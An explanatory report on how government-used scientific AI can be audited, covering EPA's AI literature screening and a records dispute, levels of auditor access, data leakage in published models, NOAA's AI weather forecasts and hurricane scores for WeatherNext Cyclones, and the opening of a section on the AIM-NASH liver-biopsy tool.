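# Auditing the Scientific AI That Governments Use

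## What it takes to check a scientific model

Government agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast the weather, assess drugs, sort evidence about chemicals and run parts of their research. The models they use learn from data through training, which adjusts numbers called weights, often billions of them, until the model's outputs match known examples. The weights determine what the model does afterwards. An audit is a structured check of a model, its data and its use against stated criteria, by someone who did not build the model.

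The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges how dangerous a chemical is partly by reading the published research on it. EPA states on its website that it uses software with AI methods to screen that literature for relevance and to extract data. Suppose the software sets aside a study that links a chemical to liver damage. The finished assessment may cite hundreds of papers, and a reader has no way to notice that one is missing. To check the software's decisions, an outsider would need the lists of papers that went in and came out, the software's version and settings, and enough time to re-read a sample of the rejected papers.

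On March 5, 2026, two groups requested records of roughly this kind under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit, and the Free Information Group asked for, among much else, records on the AI screening tools that EPA had used for seven chemicals. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency found only two sets of matching records: its 2025 inventory of AI uses and its final impact assessments for "high-impact" tools. It withheld the impact assessments under a privilege that protects internal deliberation, and said it had no records in 13 other categories. The groups announced their appeal in September.

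PEER is a party to the dispute and its press release gives only one side, but the refusal concerns documents that federal policy requires. A memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy any tool whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health, safety or rights. Such an assessment might not settle the question of the missing study, because it could describe the tool's purpose and risks without listing any rejected papers. EPA plans to use these tools more. According to E&E News' *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews*, the agency's press secretary confirmed that the chemical safety program would use AI to change how it reviews scientific information.

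### Secrecy and complexity

A system is a black box when an observer can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. A model can be a black box because its owner withholds the code or the weights (opacity by secrecy), or because nobody can trace how a given input led to a given output even when everything is published (opacity by complexity). A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add. Its weights determine whether it forecasts storms or grades biopsies, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

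Jenna Burrell drew this distinction in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. She also described another source of opacity, technical illiteracy: most people cannot read code. This is fairly easy to deal with in a government audit, since an agency or a court can hire someone who can read it.

Disclosing a scientific model ends the secrecy around it but does not make it less complex. A judge can order a company to hand over ten billion weights, but the expert who receives them will be no more able to read them than the company's own engineers are. The expert will, however, be able to test the model by running it on cases of their own choosing and examining it with interpretability methods, which explain parts of what a trained model does. Testing also requires data, a standard and somebody with the time to do it.

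### Simulations and learned models

Scientists had ways to check models long before models learned from data. A traditional simulation starts from equations that somebody wrote down, such as the laws of motion for air or water, and a program solves them approximately. The usual vocabulary for checking such a program appears in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). Verification means determining how accurately the program solves its equations. Validation means determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a result may be from the truth. (Weather forecasters use "verification" differently: for them it means scoring forecasts against what happened.)

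In the council's example, someone has a bowling ball and a 60-metre tower and wants to know how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres. The model is a single equation, t = √(2h/g), where t is the time, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The value of g is treated as unknown, except that it lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, so the answer for 100 metres could be anything from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. To narrow g down, experimenters time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a typical error of a tenth of a second. If g comes out near 9.8, a short calculation shows that the five drops fix it to within about 0.7 either way. The prediction for 100 metres then becomes 4.5 seconds, give or take 0.16.

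To verify this model, the experimenters compare the computer's answer with one they calculate by hand from the formula. To validate it, they drop the ball from 60 metres, a height they left out when they estimated g, and compare the measured time with the predicted one. In the council's example the two agree well. The uncertainty quantification, "give or take 0.16", is incomplete because it allows for the stopwatch and the unknown g but assumes that the equation still holds at 100 metres. The equation ignores air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball but would matter a good deal for a basketball. The council acknowledges that even in this simple example, confidence in the 100-metre figure "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner." Real models have many inputs instead of one height, so observations are spread thinly and almost any new case lies outside the tested range.

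A learned model replaces the equation with a flexible curve fitted to the pairs of heights and times. Between 10 and 50 metres, the curve may do as well as the formula. At 100 metres, nothing makes it follow the law of gravity, and it contains no g that a physicist could compare with a textbook. Verification in the older sense no longer applies, because there are no equations of motion to solve. An engineer can confirm that the training code runs as intended, or that the outputs respect some physical law such as the conservation of energy. Both checks are useful, but a model could pass them and still give wrong answers.

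The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a committee's study of AI for the US Department of Energy, concluded that no methods analogous to the traditional checks exist for foundation models or map directly onto them. These are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The committee thought them suitable for exploration and advice, but wanted their use in controlling equipment and in licensing decisions to wait for better methods of assurance. It also expected AI to create demand for more physical experiments, since checking a model without equations depends almost entirely on comparing it with the world.

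On this view, validation is a matter of degree. If a model fails under some conditions, an agency can restrict it to conditions where the evidence is good, or run it in "shadow mode," recording its outputs without acting on them.

### What an auditor gets to see

How much an outsider can test depends on what the model's owner shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the levels of black-, grey- and white-box access from the literature on software testing. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed a model.

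| Access | What the auditor holds | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Running test sets; searching by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an output | The same searches, with the signals as a guide |
| White-box | All weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain the model | Calculating which inputs will cause failures; studying internal mechanisms; retraining to bring out hidden abilities |
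| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Examining data and methods; tracing faults to their source; aiming new tests at what the developer missed |

Queries can reveal failures, but even a thousand good answers do not prove that there are none unless the auditor adds assumptions about the untested cases. The result also depends on who designs the queries, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the model to pass it. Full access to the weights helps with much of this, but it does not reveal what went into training, which is also important to an audit. Casper and colleagues accordingly list examining data under outside-the-box access alone.

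Much of Casper and colleagues' argument concerns language and image models and the harmful outputs that a hostile user might provoke. A river-flood model has few hostile users, so for scientific models the techniques for provoking failures probably matter less than they do for a chatbot, and the data matter more. There is also a case for relying on queries. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some force for a model whose answers can soon be checked against the facts, because an agency may learn more from a long record of scored outputs than from examining the weights. It is much weaker for a model that predicts a chemical's toxicity, because the correct answer may not be known for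 decades.

Owners object that deeper access makes leaks more likely. Casper and colleagues propose several remedies, including an interface that lets auditors run any analysis but not copy the weights, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, which also have secrets to protect.

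### Data leakage

A model's test score is informative only if the test cases are new to the model. When test data overlap with training data, a problem researchers call data leakage, the model can score well by recalling its training data.

In drug design, for example, chemists want to predict how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Developers commonly train models for this on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 measured pairs of protein and molecule, and test them on a separate benchmark of 285 pairs. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of the test pairs had a close match in the training data, meaning a similar protein holding a similar molecule in a similar position, with a similar measured binding strength. They then trained a well-known model, Pafnucy, twice. Its typical error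 on the benchmark was 1.046 with the original training data, and 1.484 after they removed the close matches and reduced repetition within the training data. The scale is in powers of ten, so the typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30.

Two further results make it hard to attribute the original score to chemistry. A simple program that found the five most similar training pairs and averaged their binding strengths reached an error of 1.517 on the original data, close to Pafnucy's corrected figure. GEMS, a model that Graber and colleagues built, reached 1.424 on the same data after they removed all information about the protein that the molecule was supposed to bind to.

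The cleaning removed more than a tenth of the training data, and some of Pafnucy's decline could come from that loss. GEMS allows a cleaner comparison. Trained on the full original data, it had an error of 1.223 on the whole benchmark and 1.483 on the 144 test pairs that never had a near-twin. Only a small part of that gap comes from those pairs being harder, because GEMS trained on the cleaned data had an error of 1.308 overall and 1.367 on the same pairs. Graber and colleagues have their own model to promote, so their comparison with rivals calls for some caution, but there is other evidence of the leakage. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that several published models lost 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation with the measured values on a different leak-proof division of the same database.

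Leakage also takes subtler forms. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish eight types in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In one study they cite, researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. In another, images from the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets, although the claim was about new patients. Their survey found errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, with leakage in every field, and they treat the count as a lower bound. By mid-2024, the running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026).

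Kapoor and Narayanan also re-ran research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models beat decades-old statistical methods. They looked at the 12 papers that had tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four contained leakage that no reader could have caught from the text of the papers, and these were the only four that claimed complex models did better. The usual score in this field, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Correcting the errors cut the complex model's lead from 0.14 to 0.01 in one paper and eliminated it in the other three.

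Querying a finished model does not reliably reveal whether its training data included the test answers. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a search of the training corpus behind a family of models for tabular data. Researchers found all 753 test rows of a standard dataset on women's employment there, including the answers. Such a model looks accurate when queried, and an auditor has to search the training data to learn why.

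### The questions a full audit would answer

A good test score is therefore one part of an audit. A full audit of a model that a government relies on would answer six questions.

1. Which version ran? Developers update models often, and a test of last spring's weights is weak evidence about a decision made with this autumn's.
2. On what data did the developer train it? Without an answer nobody can rule out leakage, or see which regions, patients or chemicals the data left out.
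3. How well does it do on unseen cases, and how firm is that figure? One civil-war model had an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.
4. Where does it stop being reliable? Models that detect pneumonia in images from one hospital have failed on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently.
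5. Who used the output, and for what? An official who glances at a prediction and an official who signs whatever it recommends run very different risks with the same model.
6. Can someone else reproduce the result? Graber and colleagues set out to retrain the leading models in their field and managed it with two. For most of the others they ran into missing code, missing instructions or data they could not obtain.

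With black-box access, an auditor can test a model on unseen cases, provided they have fresh data, and can partly determine where it stops being reliable. The developer holds the training data. Only the agency knows who used an output and which version produced it, and only if somebody kept logs and model documentation at the time. Reproducing results is difficult even for people with full access. The National Academies committee notes that the same training procedure can yield different outputs because of random starting weights and differences in hardware.

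### Who does the checking

A regulator is best placed to ask for documents and test results early, because it can refuse to approve a company's product without them. But when the agency is itself the user, as EPA is with its screening software, it has to answer the questions it would normally ask a company.

Courts get involved later, and only if someone brings a dispute. A judge can order one side to show its code to the other, or strike down a decision that an agency cannot justify. In the United States, judges who review an agency's decision work mainly from the administrative record, the documents on which the agency relied, and do not run their own experiments. An agency that cannot explain what a model contributed therefore risks having its decision struck down. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports warnings from former federal officials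 that courts may overturn actions in which AI played a part. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Both pieces are about writing regulations, a broader subject than scientific models, but agencies have a duty to give reasons in either case.

Independent scientists have skill and the freedom to choose what they check, and most of what is known about leakage comes from them. But they cannot compel anyone to share code or data, so they depend on what others choose to release. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil-war papers because the papers' code and data were public.

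A citizen can request records and sue when the agency refuses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about a Medicare programme that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. By October it had obtained records, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published and criticised in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The programme is not a scientific model, but people can seek records about one in the same way. Getting the records took a lawsuit and several months, and a citizen who wants to know whether a model's outputs were correct would still have to find a scientist to read the documents.

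Two of the cases below, DNA-matching software in American courts and a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, involve conventional software, which programmers wrote line by line rather than training it on data. This report includes them because courts have ruled on their opacity and on what the people affected by a program's output were entitled to see.

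## AI weather forecasts checked against what happened

A weather forecast is easier to check than most scientific predictions, because the weather it describes arrives within days. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the US National Weather Service, has long scored its forecasts against the weather that followed, and now scores AI models too. In December 2025 it began running three AI systems every day alongside its physics-based models.

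The Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) produces one forecast for the whole globe, up to 16 days ahead. It is the counterpart of the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's main physics model. AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 slightly different forecasts, whose spread indicates roughly how uncertain the weather is. As Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, each forecast starts from a slightly altered estimate of the present weather, and the developers also varied the model's weights by using versions saved during training. HGEFS combines these forecasts with the 31 from GEFS, NOAA's physics ensemble, to make 62.

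NOAA built the AI systems by fine-tuning GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training, in this case with NOAA's own data. *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast has 36.7 million weights, which is few by the standards of a chatbot. It builds a forecast in steps of six hours.

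1. The program loads two snapshots of the atmosphere, one for now and one for six hours ago. Each gives temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at points about 28 km apart, at 13 levels from the ground upwards.
2. A first network layer, the encoder, converts these values to a mesh of points that covers the globe more sparsely than the original grid.
3. Sixteen further layers pass information along the mesh. Some links join neighbouring points and others span long distances, so a disturbance over the Pacific can affect the result for Europe after a few passes.
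4. A decoder converts the result back to the original grid. This is the predicted weather six hours from now.
5. The program treats that prediction as the new present and repeats the process. Sixty-four rounds make a 16-day forecast.

None of the steps solves an equation of motion. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that developers built such models to "tease out patterns and relationships" from historical records. The snapshots still depend on physics. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured, so NOAA combines their readings with a short physics forecast to estimate the rest. Meteorologists call the result an analysis, and AIGFS needs one to start.

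DeepMind trained GraphCast on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and then on the Centre's operational analyses up to 2021. Tabas and colleagues fine-tuned it on NOAA analyses from March 2021 to the end of 2022 and tested it on all of 2023. Testing on a later year than the training data guards against the simplest kind of data leakage. They had to write their own training program because DeepMind's was too closely tied to the company's internal computers to share. Without DeepMind's program, an agency with the model's full weights still lacked part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

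### Scoring the whole atmosphere

The most common measure of a global forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE). The scorer squares the difference between forecast and truth at every grid point, averages the squares and takes the square root. The average gives less weight to points near the poles, where a latitude-longitude grid places them closer together. If a forecast misses by 1, 1 and 4 degrees at three equally weighted places, the plain average error is 2 degrees but the RMSE is √6, or about 2.4, because squaring gives the large error more weight.

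A forecaster could get a fairly low RMSE by predicting typical July weather every day in July. Scorers therefore also use the anomaly correlation coefficient. They subtract the long-term average for each place, date and hour from both the forecast and the truth, then calculate how well the two sets of departures match. A score of 1 means the patterns agree perfectly.

Over 730 forecasts for 2023, the fine-tuned model had a lower root-mean-square error than the GFS for wind, humidity and rainfall beyond about two days. At ten days, its error was about 10% lower for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard summary of large-scale weather. It did worse than the GFS in the first two days. Tabas and colleagues suspect they trained it too much on long sequences of steps or had too little NOAA data.

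These scores compare forecasts with an analysis, which is itself partly calculated, and the choice of analysis can change which model scores better. Tabas and colleagues found that the AI model's errors in near-surface temperature were larger than those of the GFS for the first four or five days when scored against NOAA's analysis, but smaller after the first day when scored against ERA5. They attribute this to noticeable differences between the two analyses and to the model's continued resemblance to ERA5, from which it mostly learned. An auditor would also want the forecasts scored against thermometer readings.

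### Cheaper, longer and weaker on hurricanes

NOAA's launch announcement, reprinted in ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, says that a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs and takes about 40 minutes. The comparison somewhat favors AIGFS because it uses a coarser grid, 28 km against 13 km for the GFS. AIGEFS, which Wang and colleagues compare with a physics ensemble of the same resolution, needs 9% of that ensemble's computing. TechSpot reports that the savings also exclude the energy used in training.

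The gain in forecast range is less clear. The announcement says AIGEFS extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, but later describes its skill as "comparable" to that of the physics ensemble. Wang and colleagues also call the two comparable, while NCEP's *AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, a page from the NOAA centre that runs the models, gives the gain as one day. Both descriptions could be true if AIGEFS does better only for some variables or at some ranges, but the headline number doesn't show whether this is the case. NOAA's documents agree that the hybrid, HGEFS, outperforms both ensembles on most measures.

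AIGFS improved forecasts of hurricanes' paths but worsened forecasts of their wind speeds. Tabas and colleagues think the most likely cause is that GraphCast's training minimised squared error. Suppose a storm with 100-knot winds is equally likely to reach either of two neighbouring grid squares, while the other stays calm. A forecast that puts the full storm in one square is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 100 knots in both squares, for a total squared error of 20,000, so its average is 10,000. A forecast of 50 knots in both squares always has a total of 5,000. Training on squared error therefore favours forecasting a weaker storm spread across both squares, even though the real storm will hit only one of them at full strength.

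NOAA has given conflicting accounts of how far it has fixed this. In its December announcement, it lists degraded hurricane intensity as a weakness of version 1.0. In its change log for the same version, it describes two training changes, including a new error measure meant to stop penalizing sharp storms, and calls intensity forecasts "now comparable to the GFS forecast." HGEFS had the same weakness when Wang and colleagues described it in October 2025. It predicted hurricane tracks better than the physics ensemble did, but intensity worse.

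Outsiders can settle such a question themselves. NOAA has put the core model, its weights and its training scripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and NOAA's analyses are public. NSF Unidata, a US programme that supplies weather data, distributes the output of all three systems. Until June 2026, anyone who wanted a running score had to calculate it. *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (Levit, 2026) reports that on June 17, six months after the launch, the Weather Service added two websites that plot the AI systems' performance against both observations and analyses. The notice does not mention hurricane scores.

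Shi, Bentley and colleagues report in *Development of Operational Verification Capability* that the first results showed a statistically significant improvement over the GFS in anomaly correlation and a smaller temperature bias over the United States. They plan new measures designed for AI models, whose errors differ from those of physics models. This seems sensible, because the standard error measure helped to produce the forecasts of weak hurricanes.

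### WeatherNext Cyclones before and after its release

WeatherNext Cyclones has attracted more attention from hurricane forecasters than any other AI model, but its weights were secret for more than a year. Google DeepMind developed it with researchers at Colorado State University and the National Hurricane Center, the part of the Weather Service that issues official hurricane forecasts. The center used it during the 2025 season, the first in which AI models were part of its live operations. Google released the code and weights on August 6, 2026, together with an article in *Nature*.

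WeatherNext Cyclones was trained jointly on global weather data and historical records of nearly 5,000 storms, including their positions and wind speeds. For each part of the map, it predicts the probability that a cyclone is there and the properties the cyclone would have. It therefore does not have to estimate a storm's strength from a smoothed wind map, the step that caused GraphCast's errors in storm strength.

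While the weights were secret, outsiders could still check the forecasts. Google displayed them live on a public website, Weather Lab, where anyone could compare them with the storms that followed. Live forecasts rule out data leakage because the training data can't include storms that haven't happened yet. *Nature* published the referees' reports with Alet (2026), *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, and they show that at least one referee had already scored live forecasts independently. That referee found them better than existing models on intensity and rapid strengthening.

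The same referee complained of a "general lack of transparency" in the first draft, which omitted the exact architecture and the number of weights. In the second round, the referee ran a demonstration program successfully but noted that it contained neither the architecture nor the weights. Another referee thought the code was sufficient because a reader could combine it with the public GraphCast code and train a similar model. But that would have been a new model, and its performance would have been weak evidence about the one the Hurricane Center was using.

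Without the weights, outsiders couldn't rerun the model on an old storm, test how changes to the starting conditions affected the forecast, or try it on an invented storm. They also couldn't confirm which version had produced a given forecast. This mattered because Google changed the program that tracks storms in the model's output mid-season, in September 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the Miami television station's hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, notes that the change may have affected the season's scores. In 2026 Google also raised the maximum number of forecasts in the ensemble from 50 to 1,000, so the 2025 and 2026 scores come from different configurations.

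The release changed most of this. Google says it contains model code, trained weights and demonstration notebooks, and it includes the cyclone models. A small version runs on a free online service, so a student could now do some of the experiments that a *Nature* referee was unable to do.

### Two seasons of hurricane scores

The Hurricane Center scores every model by the same rules. Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual center. Intensity error is the difference between its predicted and actual maximum wind speed. The actual values come from the best track, a record that the agency's experts draw up after each storm, using their judgment to smooth out short wobbles.

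Some seasons have easier storms than others, so the center also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track uses only a storm's recent motion and how past storms moved. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average error three days ahead was 293.5 nautical miles. WeatherNext Cyclones had an average error of 66.5 nautical miles, a skill of 77%. The official forecast's error was 81.4 (72%) and the GFS's was 128.6 (56%). These figures and those in the table come from the center's official scoring, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

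| 2025 average error | Atlantic: WeatherNext | Atlantic: official | Eastern Pacific: WeatherNext | Eastern Pacific: official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track, 1 day (nautical miles) | 26.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Track, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| Track, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 87.3 | 111.9 |
| Intensity, 1 day (knots) | 9.4 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| Intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
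| Intensity, 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

The model predicted storm tracks very well. In the Atlantic, it beat the official forecast at seven of the eight lead times the center scores and lost narrowly at five days. Its intensity forecasts were roughly as accurate as those of human forecasters in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific. The samples are small, with 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and they leave out the first storms of the season, when the model was not yet available.

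Two things complicate the comparison. The forecasters had the model's output when they wrote the official forecasts, so some of their accuracy may come from the model. The scorers also have ties to the model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's post about the release, lists Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin as co-authors of the *Nature* article. By the strict definition of an audit, somebody else should do the scoring. The risk of bias seems modest here, because the scoring rules are older than the model and apply to every model, and the result was unflattering to the scorers' own employer.

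The company's post also summarises the results in *Nature*. On storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones gained more than a day over other leading models in predicting track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. Its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. DeepMind equates this improvement to a decade of ordinary progress. The live scores from 2025 also show the model ahead on track, and they are more convincing evidence because DeepMind ran the earlier test after the storms were over.

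Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures from Franklin for 2026 through September 6, which are not yet official. The model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It matched the official forecast on intensity, but a method that blends several models and corrects their known biases did better than both.

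Average error also doesn't show how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the lowest track error overall, but its early forecasts swung back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager who has to order an evacuation may prefer a forecast that is slightly worse on average but does not reverse every six hours. The Hurricane Center also measures this consistency, but its published comparison for 2023 to 2025 does not include the DeepMind model.

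### When a good record is enough

When a model has a strong record, one can argue that nobody needs to know how it works. Google made a version of this argument to European lawmakers, and it is a good argument for ordinary weather. AIGFS runs four times a day, producing about 1,460 global forecasts a year. If it began to misjudge winter temperatures in Ohio, the error would show up in its scores within weeks, probably long before anybody found the cause among the model's 36.7 million weights.

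The record has to cover the quantity the user cares about. In 2025 the European Centre's own AI model was excellent at forecasting hurricane tracks but, as Lowry reports, worse than a simple baseline at forecasting intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. The centre introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to 2025's storms. Scoring the forecasts exposed the fault and let the developers measure how well the correction worked.

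Rare disasters are harder. Suppose that a model fails badly on some fraction p of the strongest hurricanes, and that the storms are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When that chance falls below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so a statistician rejects any p that high at 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that a clean record still allows is the one that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

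p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten storms, this limit is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%, so a model that has handled ten great hurricanes without a failure might still fail on one in four. The limit falls to 3% after 100 storms without a failure, and to 1% after about 300.

The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record. A model that forecast all three correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 63%. Cangialosi and colleagues count 23 episodes of rapid intensification in the Atlantic that year, in which a storm's winds rose by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. If a model forecast all 23 correctly and the episodes were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 12%. But the season had only 13 storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to be right or wrong together. If each storm counts once, the limit is at least 21%.

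Adding storms from other oceans enlarges the sample, but it is only useful if the model behaves the same way there. One of the *Nature* referees doubted that assumption and asked whether patterns from the well-measured North Atlantic might cause the model to make errors over the Indian Ocean.

Supporters of the DeepMind model most often mention Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. According to NOAA's slides on the storm, the National Hurricane Center predicted four days before landfall that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and its track was off by only 11 nautical miles. The DeepMind model was the best individual model for track, while the GFS forecast wrongly showed the storm turning away before it reached the island. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single storm. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace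 Hogsett*, Hogsett warns against judging a tool by one success or failure.

### Storms outside the record

The calculation above also assumes that the next storm resembles the ones already scored. That assumption fails for a storm stronger than any in the training data, however many ordinary storms the AI model has forecast correctly. The curve fitted to the bowling-ball drops had the same problem at 100 metres. A physics model at least applies the same equations of motion to an unprecedented storm as to a weak one. But it can also fail, because it approximates processes too small for its grid, and those approximations may have been tuned to familiar weather.

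One way to test for this is to remove the strongest storms from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it can forecast them. An auditor needs the training data, the training code and a lot of computing power to do this, because querying the model is not enough. A university could run the experiment on GraphCast because NOAA has published its scripts. If the retrained model gave every removed storm the strength of the strongest one it had trained on, its scores for everyday weather might hardly change.

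Understanding how the model works would help to predict such failures, but even its developers know little about this. Meteorologists had long thought that accurate intensity forecasts required a very fine grid, because a hurricane's strength depends on processes close to its core. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity accurately with a 28 km grid, and a smaller version performs well with 111 km. DeepMind calls the reason an open research question. Presumably the model infers a storm's strength from its surroundings and from how similar storms developed. If so, it could go wrong when the surroundings look familiar but the core behaves unusually, and nobody can yet say when that would happen. Hogsett expects research into why AI models give the answers they do to explain this more fully in a few years.

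This is a reason for caution about extremes more than for a return to the older models. Scientists wrote the equations in the GFS and can explain every one, yet its hurricane forecasts in 2025 were its worst in more than two decades. Anyone who chose it over the DeepMind model because it was easier to understand would have had almost twice the error in three-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks.

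### Keeping the physics models and the forecasters

Weather agencies can use both physics and AI models. Hogsett thinks the two are useful together because they make different errors, and HGEFS offers some support for this. If two forecasts have unrelated errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the typical error by about 29%. The real gain is smaller because NOAA's physics and AI ensembles start from the same snapshots and so share some mistakes. Using both also helps when a storm has no precedent, because if the two kinds of model disagree, the forecaster at least has a warning that one of them is wrong.

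The AI models also depend on the physics models. A physics model helps produce both ERA5 and the snapshot from which each AI forecast begins. An agency that shut down its physics system to save money would lose the starting point for its AI forecasts and, in time, the source of new training data.

Hogsett answered with "a resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI would replace human forecasters, though he has an obvious interest in the matter. He supported this by describing the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, but according to the center's own figures, that was not true of most Atlantic track forecasts in 2025. The better argument for human forecasters is their other work. They kept the Lowell forecast steady, they gather and check the observations that every model depends on, and they turn dozens of conflicting outputs into one warning. Cangialosi and colleagues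 also found that official forecasts for 2023 to 2025 detected rapid intensification more often than the models available at the time, though most of that period predates the DeepMind model.

People outside the profession also seem to prefer the older methods. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, surveyed 6,000 UK adults and found that 87.7% had confidence in physics-based forecasts and 49.4% in forecasts from machine learning. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) reports that 30% were "very confident" in the physics-based forecasts and 11% in the machine-learning ones. Most respondents had probably never compared the forecasts themselves, so the answers measure how they feel about descriptions of the two methods. Those feelings still matter to a weather service, because a hurricane warning only helps people who act on it.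 Edward Pope, who led the study, concluded that agencies must demonstrate the value of the new methods "in ways that matter to people." NOAA's verification pages are public, but a plot of anomaly correlation is unlikely to persuade someone deciding whether to leave home.

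## An AI tool for liver biopsies tested by European and US regulators

Regulators in Europe and the United States have assessed AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in drug trials. Such scores are harder to check than a storm forecast, which can be compared within days with the storm's actual path. When a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue, judges how badly a liver is scarred, the only check is usually the judgment of other pathologists, who often disagree.

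The trials concern MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Doctors called it NASH until 2023, which is where the tool's name comes from. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease trials* (2025) reports that between 1.5% and 6.5% of US adults have it. PathAI, a company in Boston, developed the tool and asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to "qualify" it, which allows drug companies to submit its scores as evidence without proving again that the method works. The EMA announced the qualification in March 2025 and the FDA in December 2025. Neither had qualified an AI tool before.

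### Four scores and a panel of experts

A pathologist scores four features of a liver biopsy. Steatosis (the build-up of fat) and lobular inflammation (clusters of immune cells in the liver tissue) each get a score from 0 to 3. Ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) gets a score from 0 to 2. These three scores add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. The fourth feature, fibrosis (scarring), has stages from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis).

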